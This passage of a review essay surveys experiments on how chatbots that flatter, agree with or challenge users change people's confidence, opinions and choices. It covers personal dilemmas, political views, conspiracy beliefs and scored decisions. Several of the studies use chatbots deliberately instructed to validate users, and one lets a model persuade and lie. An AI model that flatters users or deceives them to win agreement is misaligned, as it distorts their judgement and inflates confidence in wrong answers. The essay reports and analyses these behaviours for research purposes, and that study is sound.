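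The averages given here are rough estimates from the percentages in the table. In the live chat, people rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after affirmation and 4.2 after disapproval. In the imagined conflicts, the averages were about 5.3 and 3.3 in one experiment and 5.1 and 3.6 in the other. The averages after affirmation are nearly the same in all three, while those after disapproval vary a good deal. Perhaps people resist disapproval when the behaviour is their own. But they may also have started with a higher opinion of their own behaviour than of a stranger's, which can't be determined without a rating taken beforehand.

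The Michigan researchers did take that earlier rating. Ratings rose after agreement, which suggests that affirmation caused at least part of the Stanford gap. The researchers can't say how much, because the two studies used different scales and asked about different things.

### Deference to advice about everyday dilemmas

The replies in the Stanford study were judgements of something the user had already done. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied advice on what to do next. They asked whether people follow such advice because of its reasons or simply because the AI recommends it. Their dilemmas set self-interest against consideration for others. In one, somebody has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants, all in the UK, answered on a 100-point slider from the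 selfish option to the altruistic one.

In the first study, 189 people read either selfish or altruistic advice, which the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read the altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the attribution did not significantly affect their answers.

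The second study gave 490 participants direct experience of a good or bad adviser. They first answered a dilemma, then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions. It gave sensible replies to half of them and nonsense to the rest, such as recommending daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. AdviceAI then advised everyone on the original dilemma, and participants answered it again.

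People's answers moved by an average of 18.5 points in one direction or the other. Selfish advice shifted them about 18 points towards the selfish option, and the paper's regression gives almost exactly the same shift whether people had earlier seen nonsense or good replies. Altruistic advice had a smaller effect, of about 6 points after good replies and 11 after nonsense. The nonsense had badly damaged participants' opinion of AdviceAI, but there was no sign that it made them less likely to follow the advice.

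The third study tested whether the reasons in the advice were what persuaded people. It gave 663 people selfish advice in one of three forms: with sensible reasons, with no reasons (a bare recommendation lengthened with a restatement of the dilemma), or with absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for $200. The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it.

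Advice with sensible reasons did not move people significantly more than a bare recommendation. The paper's averages imply a shift of about 10 points with sensible reasons and 7 without, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference that small. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI's recommendation as long as nothing in the advice looks obviously wrong, which is what they mean by deference that is not blind. People check the advice itself, though not very hard, and seem to give little weight to the adviser's record.

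### Flattering and neutral replies to three moral dilemmas

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, studied far fewer people but also interviewed them. Their 31 Korean participants, aged 20 to 41 and all familiar with AI, worked through three dilemmas. In one, a friend has confessed to a crime that an innocent person is suspected of. In another, a friend is about to marry someone unfaithful. In the third, a sibling's failing business needs money, and giving it would endanger the participant's own relationship. Participants made a choice, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it in a live chat and then rated their confidence again.

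Each participant discussed three dilemmas, each with a different style of chatbot. The first praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative. The second withheld judgement and told participants the decision was theirs alone. The researchers count this as a passive form of sycophancy because it doesn't challenge people. The third was neutral and raised the advantages and disadvantages of both options.

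Confidence rose by 9.0 points after praise, 8.4 after withheld judgement and 4.7 after the neutral conversation, even though it brought up objections. Some of that last increase may come from people thinking about the dilemma for longer.

The neutral style was uncomfortable at first, and some participants found its questions confrontational. But participants scored higher on an open-mindedness questionnaire afterwards. On the part that measures freedom from dogmatism, they averaged 5.18 out of 7 after the neutral chat, compared with 4.09 after praise and 4.29 after withheld judgement. In the interviews, people said their positions had become more "concrete" after facing objections. One participant saw "no need to talk anymore" after being praised.

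With 31 people each trying all three styles, the study can support a fairly large difference in open-mindedness between the neutral style and the other two. It is too small to show whether praise and withheld judgement differ in their effect on confidence (9.0 against 8.4), and the estimated sizes of all these effects are rough. Participants changed their choice in three of 93 sessions (3.2 percent), so the true rate could easily be under 1 percent or as high as 9 percent. The interviews are more useful as a source of explanations to test in larger studies.

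### Agreement and conflict with the Michigan result

The results are most similar to Michigan's on the effect of agreement. Like the Michigan researchers, Ryu and colleagues took ratings before and after, and found that confidence rose when the AI supported people's choices. The Stanford participants preferred the AI that affirmed them, which fits Michigan's finding that people were less interested in future use after the chatbot challenged them.

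The evidence on challenges is harder to reconcile. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them had regular conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. The researchers used a second pass to strip validating language from the neutral AI's replies. People with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. If anything, this suggests that the challenge lowered certainty, whereas the Michigan study found a significant effect only for agreement. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's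 perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral AI.

I don't think this shows that agreement is harmless. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated the sycophantic AI clearly higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity. People may also take a neutral reply as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, and this would hide part of the effect of agreement.

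The third study by Landes and colleagues conflicts with Michigan's more directly. Its participants initially leaned towards the altruistic option, averaging 25 on a scale from −50 to 50, so the selfish advice challenged most of them. Among those given sensible reasons for the advice or no reasons, the average fell to 17. This is still on the altruistic side, which suggests that people kept their choice but held it less firmly, although some may have switched. The shift was about 0.38 standard deviations of the change in people's answers. If about half of Michigan's 482 participants read a challenge, a fall in confidence of that size would almost certainly have been statistically significant.

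These experiments also don't support Atamer's suggestion that people discount an AI that disagrees with them, at least if they do so because they think less of it. Landes and colleagues lowered people's opinion of the adviser before showing them the advice, and selfish advice still influenced them just as much. The Stanford source label and the warning banners also changed what people thought of the AI without clearly changing its influence. Michigan's participants may have stayed confident for another reason, such as the subject, since people probably hold firmer views about whether to forgive a partner who cheated than about who should get a used laptop.

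## Conversations in which a chatbot argues against the user's opinion

Political opinions are a good test of whether people discount an AI that disagrees with them, because many people hold such opinions firmly and have already heard the opposing case. Experiments on politics and false beliefs also tend to be larger than those on personal dilemmas, and many let participants argue with the chatbot. In some of these experiments, people thought less of a chatbot that challenged them but still moved towards its position.

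### Less trust and more changed minds

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. Each person talked for five to ten rounds with one of three chatbots built on GPT-3.5. The first opposed whatever the participant argued, the second reinforced it, and the third gave one argument for each side. Participants stated their position before and after the discussion, and the researchers counted any change, including a move to "not sure".

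| Chatbot | Participants | Changed their opinion | Average trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 5.17 |
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 5.49 |

The opposing chatbot was the least trusted of the three, yet the people who talked to it changed their opinions most often. This would not be expected if people gave advice less weight because they thought less of the adviser. In the Michigan study, participants also gave the challenging AI worse ratings, but their confidence did not fall significantly. This contrast is puzzling because losing some confidence in a position should be easier than abandoning it.

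The evidence for the difference in opinion change is weaker than it appears from the percentages. The paper's summary table reports that the opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the reinforcing one, but the main text reports that this difference was not significant. A chi-square test on the counts narrowly supports the main text, with a p-value of about 0.056. The p-value for the comparison with the balanced chatbot is 0.03. Neither would meet the stricter threshold of 0.017 that Song and colleagues applied when they compared pairs of groups on how participants talked to a human partner afterwards.

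A third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything they said also changed their opinion, so probably many participants had no settled view at the start. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the topic is abstract, that few people build their identity around it, and that participants may have assumed the chatbot knew more than they did.

Factors other than disagreement may also have lowered trust. The chatbot always had to oppose the participant, so it switched sides when someone began to agree with it, and two people complained that it was inconsistent. Another three found it pushy or rigid, and one contrasted it with "a real participant", much as participants in the Michigan study called the challenging AI machine-like. Others praised its reasoning.

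### Agreement and disagreement against a common baseline

Song and colleagues had no group that discussed something else, and the Michigan press release doesn't describe one either. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments with 3,285 people, and the first shows why such a group is useful. Its 1,083 US participants had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The design, as described by Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, had four groups:

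- One discussed gun control with a chatbot that had instructions to validate their views.
- One discussed it with a "disagreeable" chatbot that had instructions to question their beliefs and open them up to other perspectives.
- One discussed it with a baseline chatbot.
- A control group talked to the chatbot about owning dogs and cats.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. These effects are small but nearly equal in size. If people generally accepted agreement and dismissed disagreement, the second effect should have been much closer to zero.

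Rathje and colleagues' results on confidence, which they call certainty, are more directly comparable with the Michigan study. The sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 points in the first experiment. Rathje and colleagues report that, across all three experiments, disagreeable chatbots lowered it, even though participants saw those chatbots as highly biased and the sycophantic ones as unbiased. Participants in the Michigan study also thought poorly of the AI that challenged them.

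The second experiment extended the work to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots offered facts, while others only validated or disagreed. When the chatbots offered facts, people who talked to the sycophantic version ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Without facts, the two groups did not differ. Enjoyment depended on validation instead. A chatbot might therefore persuade people without annoying them if it gave opposing facts and acknowledged what was reasonable in their position, but the experiment did not test that combination.

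The sycophantic chatbots in this paper were instructed to validate users, so their results are not evidence that ordinary chatbots make people more extreme. The researchers had predicted that baseline GPT-4o would also make attitudes more extreme, but Iyer reports that it did not do so significantly. That result covers one model and one topic, so it doesn't rule out the effect in other baseline chatbots, but the 2.68 points should not be applied to them.

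### Switching sides and losing conviction

Extremity is an awkward measure of persuasion. It usually means distance from the middle of the scale, so someone who moves from 80 to 20 out of 100 has switched sides completely and is exactly as extreme as before. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, the 304-person experiment that sorts people into five kinds of response, avoids the problem by measuring two things separately. Its researchers subtract 50 from every rating, so that positive and negative numbers stand for opposite sides. With x₁ as the rating before the AI response, x₂ as the rating after it, and a as +1 or −1 depending on which side the AI took:

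- A *belief switch* has occurred if x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.
- The *belief shift* is a × (x₂ − x₁), which is positive when the person moves towards the AI.

Suppose a man rates his agreement with a statement at 80, which becomes +30, and the AI argues against it. If he drops to 65, he has shifted 15 points towards the AI without switching. If he drops to 40, he has shifted 40 points and switched.

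Participants rated controversial opinions from a Reddit forum and factual claims with a known answer. After each rating, they read a short AI response, which they couldn't reply to, and rated the statement again. For opinions, the researchers had the AI oppose the participant half the time. The share of opinions on which the participant and the AI agreed rose from 50 percent before the response to 65.2 percent after it. At least three in ten of the opposing responses must therefore have led people to switch sides, and more if anyone turned against an opinion after the AI had agreed with them.

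In a rough comparison, participants shifted in the AI's direction more often when it disagreed with them than when it agreed. Across both tasks, the AI contradicted participants in about 43 percent of trials. They switched to its side in 21.0 percent of all trials and kept their own side with less conviction in another 9.0 percent, which together is about seven in ten of the trials in which it contradicted them. They became more convinced in 28.7 percent of all trials, or about half of those in which it agreed. In the paper's regression, people also shifted about 25 points less when they thought the AI agreed with them.

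Participants' ratings moved more after the AI disagreed with them than after it agreed, the reverse of what many readers would take from the Michigan study, but part of this difference comes from the scale. Someone who starts at 80 can rise by only 20 points after agreement but can fall by 80 after disagreement. The factual half of the task also inflates the difference, since the AI always gave the correct answer there. The study had no control group, and ratings evidently fluctuated, since 19.3 percent of responses moved *away* from the AI's position. Some of those were misunderstandings, as participants misidentified which side the AI had taken in about one trial in ten. Even so, only a great deal of noise could hide a general tendency to dismiss an AI that disagrees.

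Detailed responses from the AI, with several sources and statistics, caused more switches than sparse ones. A plain tone also caused more switches than a hesitant one, but emphatic phrases such as "undoubtedly" did not cause significantly more than hesitation did. Designers who want a chatbot to challenge its users would probably do better to add evidence than to make it sound more certain.

### Chatbots that speak for a party

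The best evidence supporting the Michigan study comes from *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 1,983 US Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue that mattered to them and write out their position, which GPT-4.1 then summarized. Participants could correct the summary and rated how much they agreed with it. They then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party or the opposing one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them.

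Disagreement did not detectably change people's positions, whichever party the chatbot claimed to belong to. Each group had about 500 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between two groups. The comparison also made an effect easier to find, because the researchers compared disagreement with agreement from a member of the same party. A gap could have come from agreement strengthening people's views, disagreement weakening them, or both. Agreement may have had little room to strengthen views, since people were rating a summary of their own words and many presumably started near the top of the scale, but disagreement had plenty of room to weaken them.

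The conversations did affect how participants felt about the parties, and the researchers measured these effects on several scales:

- After a member of their own party disagreed with them, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties was 3.1 points smaller than after agreement from their own side. They mainly felt cooler towards their own party.
- After a member of the opposing party agreed with them, the gap was 5.3 points smaller, mostly because they felt warmer towards that party. They also thought its members' views on the issue were 11.3 points closer to their own.
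- Disagreement from the opposing party also appeared to narrow the gap in warmth, by 3.0 points, but this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

Only one difference between the groups remained when 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later. People who had heard disagreement from their own side still saw their party's members as 3.9 points further from their own view, down from 5.4 points straight after the conversation. Kim and colleagues also report that the conversations that ran against expectations were less satisfying.

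So a challenge can affect people in ways that asking about their own opinion wouldn't reveal. Michigan's participants might likewise have kept their confidence but changed their view of something else, such as how a reasonable person could choose differently. The press release doesn't mention any measure of this.

Kim and colleagues used the chatbot's party to test whether surprise matters. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes a related experiment in which 3,231 people in Britain and the United States received counterarguments from a language model on the issue most important to them. Evidence made people more open to other views than emotional appeals did, and a respectful tone also helped. It made no significant difference whether the argument came from a supporter of their own party or the other one. Being more open to other views falls well short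 of changing one's mind, but these results again suggest that the content of a challenge matters more than who delivers it.

### Whether people can argue back

Participants in the Michigan study may have been unable to reply to the AI, which could explain the study's result. In Tomaino and S. Jung's experiments, described earlier, the AI was more persuasive when people knew it was an AI, but not when they read a one-way message. Tomaino proposes that people argue less with an AI because the satisfaction of arguing comes from changing the other side's mind, and they think an AI won't change its mind.

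Participants in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* regularly switched sides after reading an AI's responses, even though they couldn't reply to it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* directly compares the two formats, using AI to argue against people's views on immigration and school education in either a conversation or a single message. Among people with similar starting views, the approaches generally did not differ significantly in how much they persuaded. Those subgroups had about 50 to 170 people for each approach, too few to rule out a modest advantage for conversation. But an advantage large enough to turn a clear fall in confidence into no detectable fall seems unlikely. The format could have weakened the Michigan challenge, but it probably doesn't explain the result on its own.

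Other evidence also suggests that people are willing to consider arguments from an AI that disagrees with them. In four preregistered studies with 2,061 participants, people received messages that opposed their views on polarising issues. They saw an AI source as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than a human source. They were also more receptive to the message when it came from an AI, and preliminary evidence suggested that it changed their attitudes more.

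This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that people consider disagreeable chatbots highly biased. But the comparisons differ, and a chatbot that argues against someone can seem more biased than one that agrees with them yet fairer than a human opponent. Participants in the Michigan study rated the challenging AI lower than the agreeing one, so their ratings don't show that a human would have been better placed to challenge them.

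The advantage seems to depend partly on people not suspecting the AI of having an agenda. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people discussed a policy with a chatbot. Their average support rose from 50.1 to 60.7 out of 100, but disclosing that the chatbot was there to persuade them reduced its effect. This discounting is a response to the chatbot's motives, unlike the kind Atamer proposed in the Michigan study, where the AI received lower ratings just for disagreeing. The role of motives may also explain why the warning labels described earlier had so little influence, since they told users that the chatbot might flatter them, not that anyone was trying to change their mind.

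### Conspiracy beliefs

The best-known example of a chatbot successfully arguing against false beliefs is a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which reported that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a range of conspiracy theories by about 20 percent. The chatbot answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, which a standard leaflet or fact-check cannot do. Many psychologists had previously emphasised that conspiracy theories meet needs, such as a sense of control or of belonging to a group, and doubted that facts alone would do much to reduce belief in them.

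Later work supports the effect but not the idea that AI is more persuasive than a human. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people. Discussing Covid-19 conspiracy theories with a language model reduced belief in them, especially when participants thought they were talking to a human. The full title of *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* adds that they do so "not because of but despite being perceived as AI". This paper may describe the same experiment, so it shouldn't be counted as separate confirmation. Tomaino found instead that AI persuaded people more when they knew it was AI. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts of the pandemic also distrust a technology company's chatbot, while people discussing morning exercise have no such suspicion.

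In *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a master's thesis at the University of Maryland, Conway (2025) randomly assigned 25 adults to one of two three-round conversations with a chatbot. With 15 of them, the chatbot respectfully challenged the claim that widespread fraud had occurred in the 2020 US presidential election. It invited the other ten to reconsider their favourite genre of music. The median change was zero in both groups on every measure, including confidence, strength of belief and trust in AI.

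Conway suggests that people held on to their belief about the election because they tie it to their party and their moral convictions, and because they mistrust the usual sources of information. This is plausible, but less convincing because people didn't change their minds about music either, and few would regard a favourite genre as a moral matter.

The study also provides little evidence about whether the 2024 result extends to election fraud. By the formula used earlier for Michigan, a study with a group of 15 can reliably detect only an average change of about 0.72 standard deviations or more. Conway's main measure, the median change, could also miss a large effect on a minority of people. If one believer in five abandoned a theory completely and the other four didn't move, the average belief would fall by 20 percent, but the median change would be zero. The thesis also reports that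 ChatGPT drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so participants may not all have faced equally good arguments.

### Why a factual belief may give way when a personal choice does not

A belief about what happened can be factually wrong, but a decision to forgive someone depends partly on what the person values, and a chatbot has no evidence to offer about that. If a chatbot shows that a supposed piece of evidence for election fraud was a misunderstanding, the believer has lost a reason and has to find another. Someone who has decided to forgive a cheating partner can accept every objection, agree that the partner may cheat again, and still care more about keeping the family together.

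Several of these experiments fit this account. The chatbots in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues differed in their effect on how extreme people's views were only when they supplied facts. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people shifted towards the AI by an average of 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. Conway's music conversation also fits, since no fact can show that jazz is better than country, but with only ten participants it is weak evidence.

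A gap of 4.5 points isn't very large, and people's opinions shifted a good deal. Participants in the study by Landes and colleagues moved towards selfish advice about a laptop even when the AI gave no reasons. A lack of facts therefore can't fully explain the Michigan result.

How firmly people hold a view probably matters at least as much. Participants who began with stronger beliefs shifted less in response to the AI, on both facts and opinions. The psychologists Petty, Siev and Briñol, whom Conway cites, list five qualities that make an attitude resist change: importance, certainty, moral conviction, a close link to identity, and knowledge. A person's view about infidelity is likely to have several of these, even in a hypothetical case. So is their view on a political issue they chose as important to them, which could explain why disagreement left positions unchanged in the experiment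 by Kim and colleagues, even though political issues involve many facts. Most people's views on a stranger's Reddit post, or on the relationship between economic growth and the environment, have few of these qualities, and AI changed the most minds on those subjects.

The Michigan data could provide a first test of whether conviction or the lack of facts protects people's confidence. None of the three dilemmas had a correct answer, but people presumably feel less strongly about voicing an unpopular preference among friends than about a partner who cheated. If conviction protects confidence, the challenge should have lowered it more in the dilemma about friends. The effect should be similar in all three dilemmas if the lack of facts is the reason. With about 80 people reading a challenge in each dilemma, the study could detect only a fairly large difference.

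## Decisions with money or a correct answer at stake

Because the Michigan dilemmas had no correct answer, the study can't show whether people who stayed confident after a challenge were wrong to do so. Other researchers have used decisions they could score, which had either a known answer or real money at stake. In most of these experiments, many people gave up their first answer when an AI contradicted it, and even a chatbot that mostly agreed with people shifted them from their initial positions.

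### Thirty decisions

In the broadest of these experiments, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each, drawn at random from a set of 30. Some decisions, such as estimating a taxpayer's bill, had a correct answer. Others depended on preferences, such as how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, or how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Real money was at stake in 24 of the 30. The researchers took the set from an earlier economics paper, so they couldn't pick decisions that suited a particular result.

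Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then either decided straight away or first chatted for about three minutes with a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

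The researchers define polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who lean one way and people who lean the other. Suppose that without a chatbot, people who lean towards generosity send $2.00 on average and people who lean the other way send $1.00. If the averages after a chat are $1.89 and $1.10, the gap has shrunk from $1.00 to $0.79. If individual choices have a standard deviation of $1, polarization has fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. A chatbot that pushed people further in the direction they already leaned would have widened the gap.

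The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap in the no-AI control group. Yet this chatbot was sycophantic: it raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks.

| Measure | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of its arguments that favoured the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
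| Change in the gap between the two sides' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in the gap between the two sides' confidence in their leanings | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in certainty about the final decision, tasks with a correct answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Change in certainty about the final decision, other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Change in the size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

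(All changes are in standard deviations, relative to deciding without a chatbot.)

Making the chatbot more sycophantic pushed people's choices in the direction critics fear, removing nearly all of the narrowing in the gap between the two sides. But it did not drive the sides further apart than they would have been with no chatbot.

The 0.22 is probably somewhat too high as a measure of how far people reconsidered. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone who leans towards one can only move towards the other, so random wavering would also narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced those three choices with ratings of certainty, the effect fell to about 0.14, still clearly different from zero. Wavering can't explain the whole effect, because people also made smaller errors after talking to the baseline chatbot.

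Few specialists predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3 percent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push choices apart. Only six expected both that the chatbot would draw choices together and that sycophancy would counteract that effect.

People felt surer of their *final* decision after a chat, but some of them had shifted that decision. Michigan's participants rated a choice they had already made, and the nearest equivalent here is confidence that the right answer lay on the side people first favoured. The more sycophantic chatbot raised this confidence by about 0.06 standard deviations on each side, in line with Michigan's finding that agreement makes people more confident. The baseline chatbot lowered it very slightly, and that fall was significant in only one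 of two analyses. Someone can therefore finish a conversation more confident in their final decision but less attached to their first one, and a study that asks only about the original choice would miss this.

### Why a mostly agreeable reply can change a decision

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the chatbot supplied considerations people had overlooked. Suppose a woman is leaning towards keeping her money and has three reasons for doing so. The chatbot gives her the same three arguments in favour and two against, close to the average mix in the experiment. Although the reply agrees with her on balance, the only arguments new to her are the two against keeping the money.

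Two of the published conversations show how this can happen. Three people each had $3 and could put any of it into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. The less sycophantic chatbot told a participant who was leaning towards contributing little that holding back was tempting, and that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver. But it also pointed out that everyone would end up with less if everyone held back, and that each person would have $3.60 if everyone contributed fully. The participant contributed $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot praised the instincts and past experience of another participant with the same leaning, and never mentioned the gain to the group. That person contributed nothing. These two conversations were hand-picked and the participants may have differed from the start, so they prove little, but they illustrate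 the individual choices that can lie behind an average of 62 or 77 percent.

The wider data fit this explanation reasonably well. The balance of arguments was a better predictor of how much choices converged than the chatbot's flattery or overall agreement. Convergence was no greater in tasks where people spent longer deciding, so extra thinking time is an unlikely cause. The researchers also suggest that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen, or that users may discount it, much as employers discount transcripts when every student gets an A. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities from the effect of new information.

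### Other chatbots and users' preferences

The researchers checked whether the baseline chatbot was unusually restrained, which would make these results less reassuring. They sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic version. Sycophancy did not rise significantly among models released since 2024. This comparison covers only first replies about economic decisions, and a model that is balanced about a stock fund may still side with the user in a dispute with a sister.

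Participants did not want more sycophancy either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. They are compatible with the Stanford finding that people preferred an AI that affirmed them, because the alternative in that study condemned their behaviour, while both chatbots here were agreeable. People may like some validation but gain little from more of it.

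Frequent users did not seem more vulnerable. The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest. Frequent users may be better at getting useful information out of a chatbot or at ignoring its compliments.

### Whether this carries over to personal dilemmas

Eight of the 30 tasks involved moral or social concerns, such as whether a contest's winner should share the prize with the loser. In these tasks, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the others. Both figures use the certainty ratings for two-option tasks. The difference is not significant, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign that the effect holds across both kinds of decision.

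The moral tasks alone can't support that claim. The estimated narrowing of 0.07 has a 95 percent interval that runs from a narrowing of about 0.21 to a widening of about 0.07, so the effect could be as strong as it is elsewhere, absent, or slightly reversed. The researchers warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is involved.

Even a clear result would have been hard to apply to a fight with a partner. Participants deciding how to split a stranger's prize had no past behavior of their own to defend. The chatbot also received a fair description of the problem, because the experimenters wrote the default opening message and about 86 percent of people sent it unchanged. People who ask about their own relationships write the description themselves, so the chatbot is less able to point out what they overlook. It can still ask how the other person might see things,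 but it can't calculate the answer as it could for the shared fund.

### When an AI contradicts a first answer

Most of the baseline chatbot's replies were mixed, so studies in which the AI recommends a definite answer give a cleaner test of disagreement. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted whether university students would finish their degrees or drop out. The 283 participants in the analysis saw a student's grades and background, made a first choice, received an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 42.9 percent of the time.

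How much people should have relied on the AI depends on how accurate it was. It was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73 percent. Participants were right 65.5 percent of the time at first and 72.3 percent after seeing its suggestions, so someone who copied the AI every time would have done barely better than they did. People also had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. They switched in 48 percent of the cases where the AI was right and 34 percent of those where it was wrong, which still meant rejecting good advice about half the time.

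A written explanation of which facts had influenced the AI's suggestion multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the interval runs from 2 to nearly 22. The explanations didn't reliably help people tell good advice from bad. People with no experience of AI who received written explanations switched in 77 percent of cases where the AI was right and 73 percent where it was wrong.

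Participants gave the AI's answer little scrutiny when it agreed with them, spending about half as long on their final choice. In one case, the AI agreed with everyone, but Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in its explanation telling people to pick the other answer, and 87 percent missed it. Because the AI never disagreed in that case, we can't tell how many would have noticed the instruction if it had.

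An AI can persuade far more people to switch in a live conversation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students answered science and logic questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, learning the correct answer after each discussion. In the last conversation, the AI always argued against the student's answer, and 79 percent switched. Students switched no less often when the AI's answer was false (82 percent) than when it was true (76 percent).

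That figure is higher because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade students, allowed it to lie, and chose final questions on which students' confidence averaged only 21 percent. But the earlier conversations used questions on which confidence averaged 91 percent. In the first one, before students knew anything about the AI's record, it persuaded 81 percent of those it contradicted with a true answer and 61 percent of those it contradicted with a false one.

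Certainty alone evidently did little to protect these students. But being sure about a physics problem doesn't involve the moral conviction or sense of identity that can accompany a view about infidelity. If Michigan's participants held firm because of conviction, those qualities were probably what mattered.

Jones and colleagues also found clear source discounting, which earlier experiments on personal and moral questions had not. After four conversations in which the AI had been right every time, 95 percent of students followed it in the fifth. After four in which it had been wrong every time, 61 percent did, and they rated it much less reliable. The AI lost influence because students saw proof of its errors. When students in other versions of the experiment got no feedback, they followed a consistently wrong AI 48 percent of the time and a consistently right one 38 percent. People who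 ask a chatbot whether to forgive a partner aren't given a correct answer afterwards, so they have little basis for judging which chatbot's objections to trust.

### Wrong answers and higher confidence

Confidence and accuracy rose together in the 30-task experiment, but they can also move in opposite directions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) showed this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, choosing questions that their AI would nearly always get wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

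Without money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2 percent correctly. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Access to AI also reduced "I don't know" responses from 36 percent to 6 percent in the first experiment and from 44 percent to 3 percent in its replication.

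Paying for correct answers helped somewhat. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first of these experiments, these participants asked for the AI's advice slightly less often, and the share of correct answers among people with AI rose from 10 to 17 percent. But they declined only 2 percent of the questions, so about 81 percent of their responses were wrong, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 8 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

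Marcoccia and colleagues did not record a first answer from participants, so their experiments can't compare agreement with disagreement. Many participants probably had no answer for the AI to contradict. The accuracy figures are also a poor guide to ordinary use, since the researchers picked questions the AI would fail, and newer models answered most of them correctly. But access to fluent but mostly wrong answers raised participants' confidence, which supports the Michigan researchers' warning that confidence can rise without better reasoning.

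### When people dismiss a contradiction

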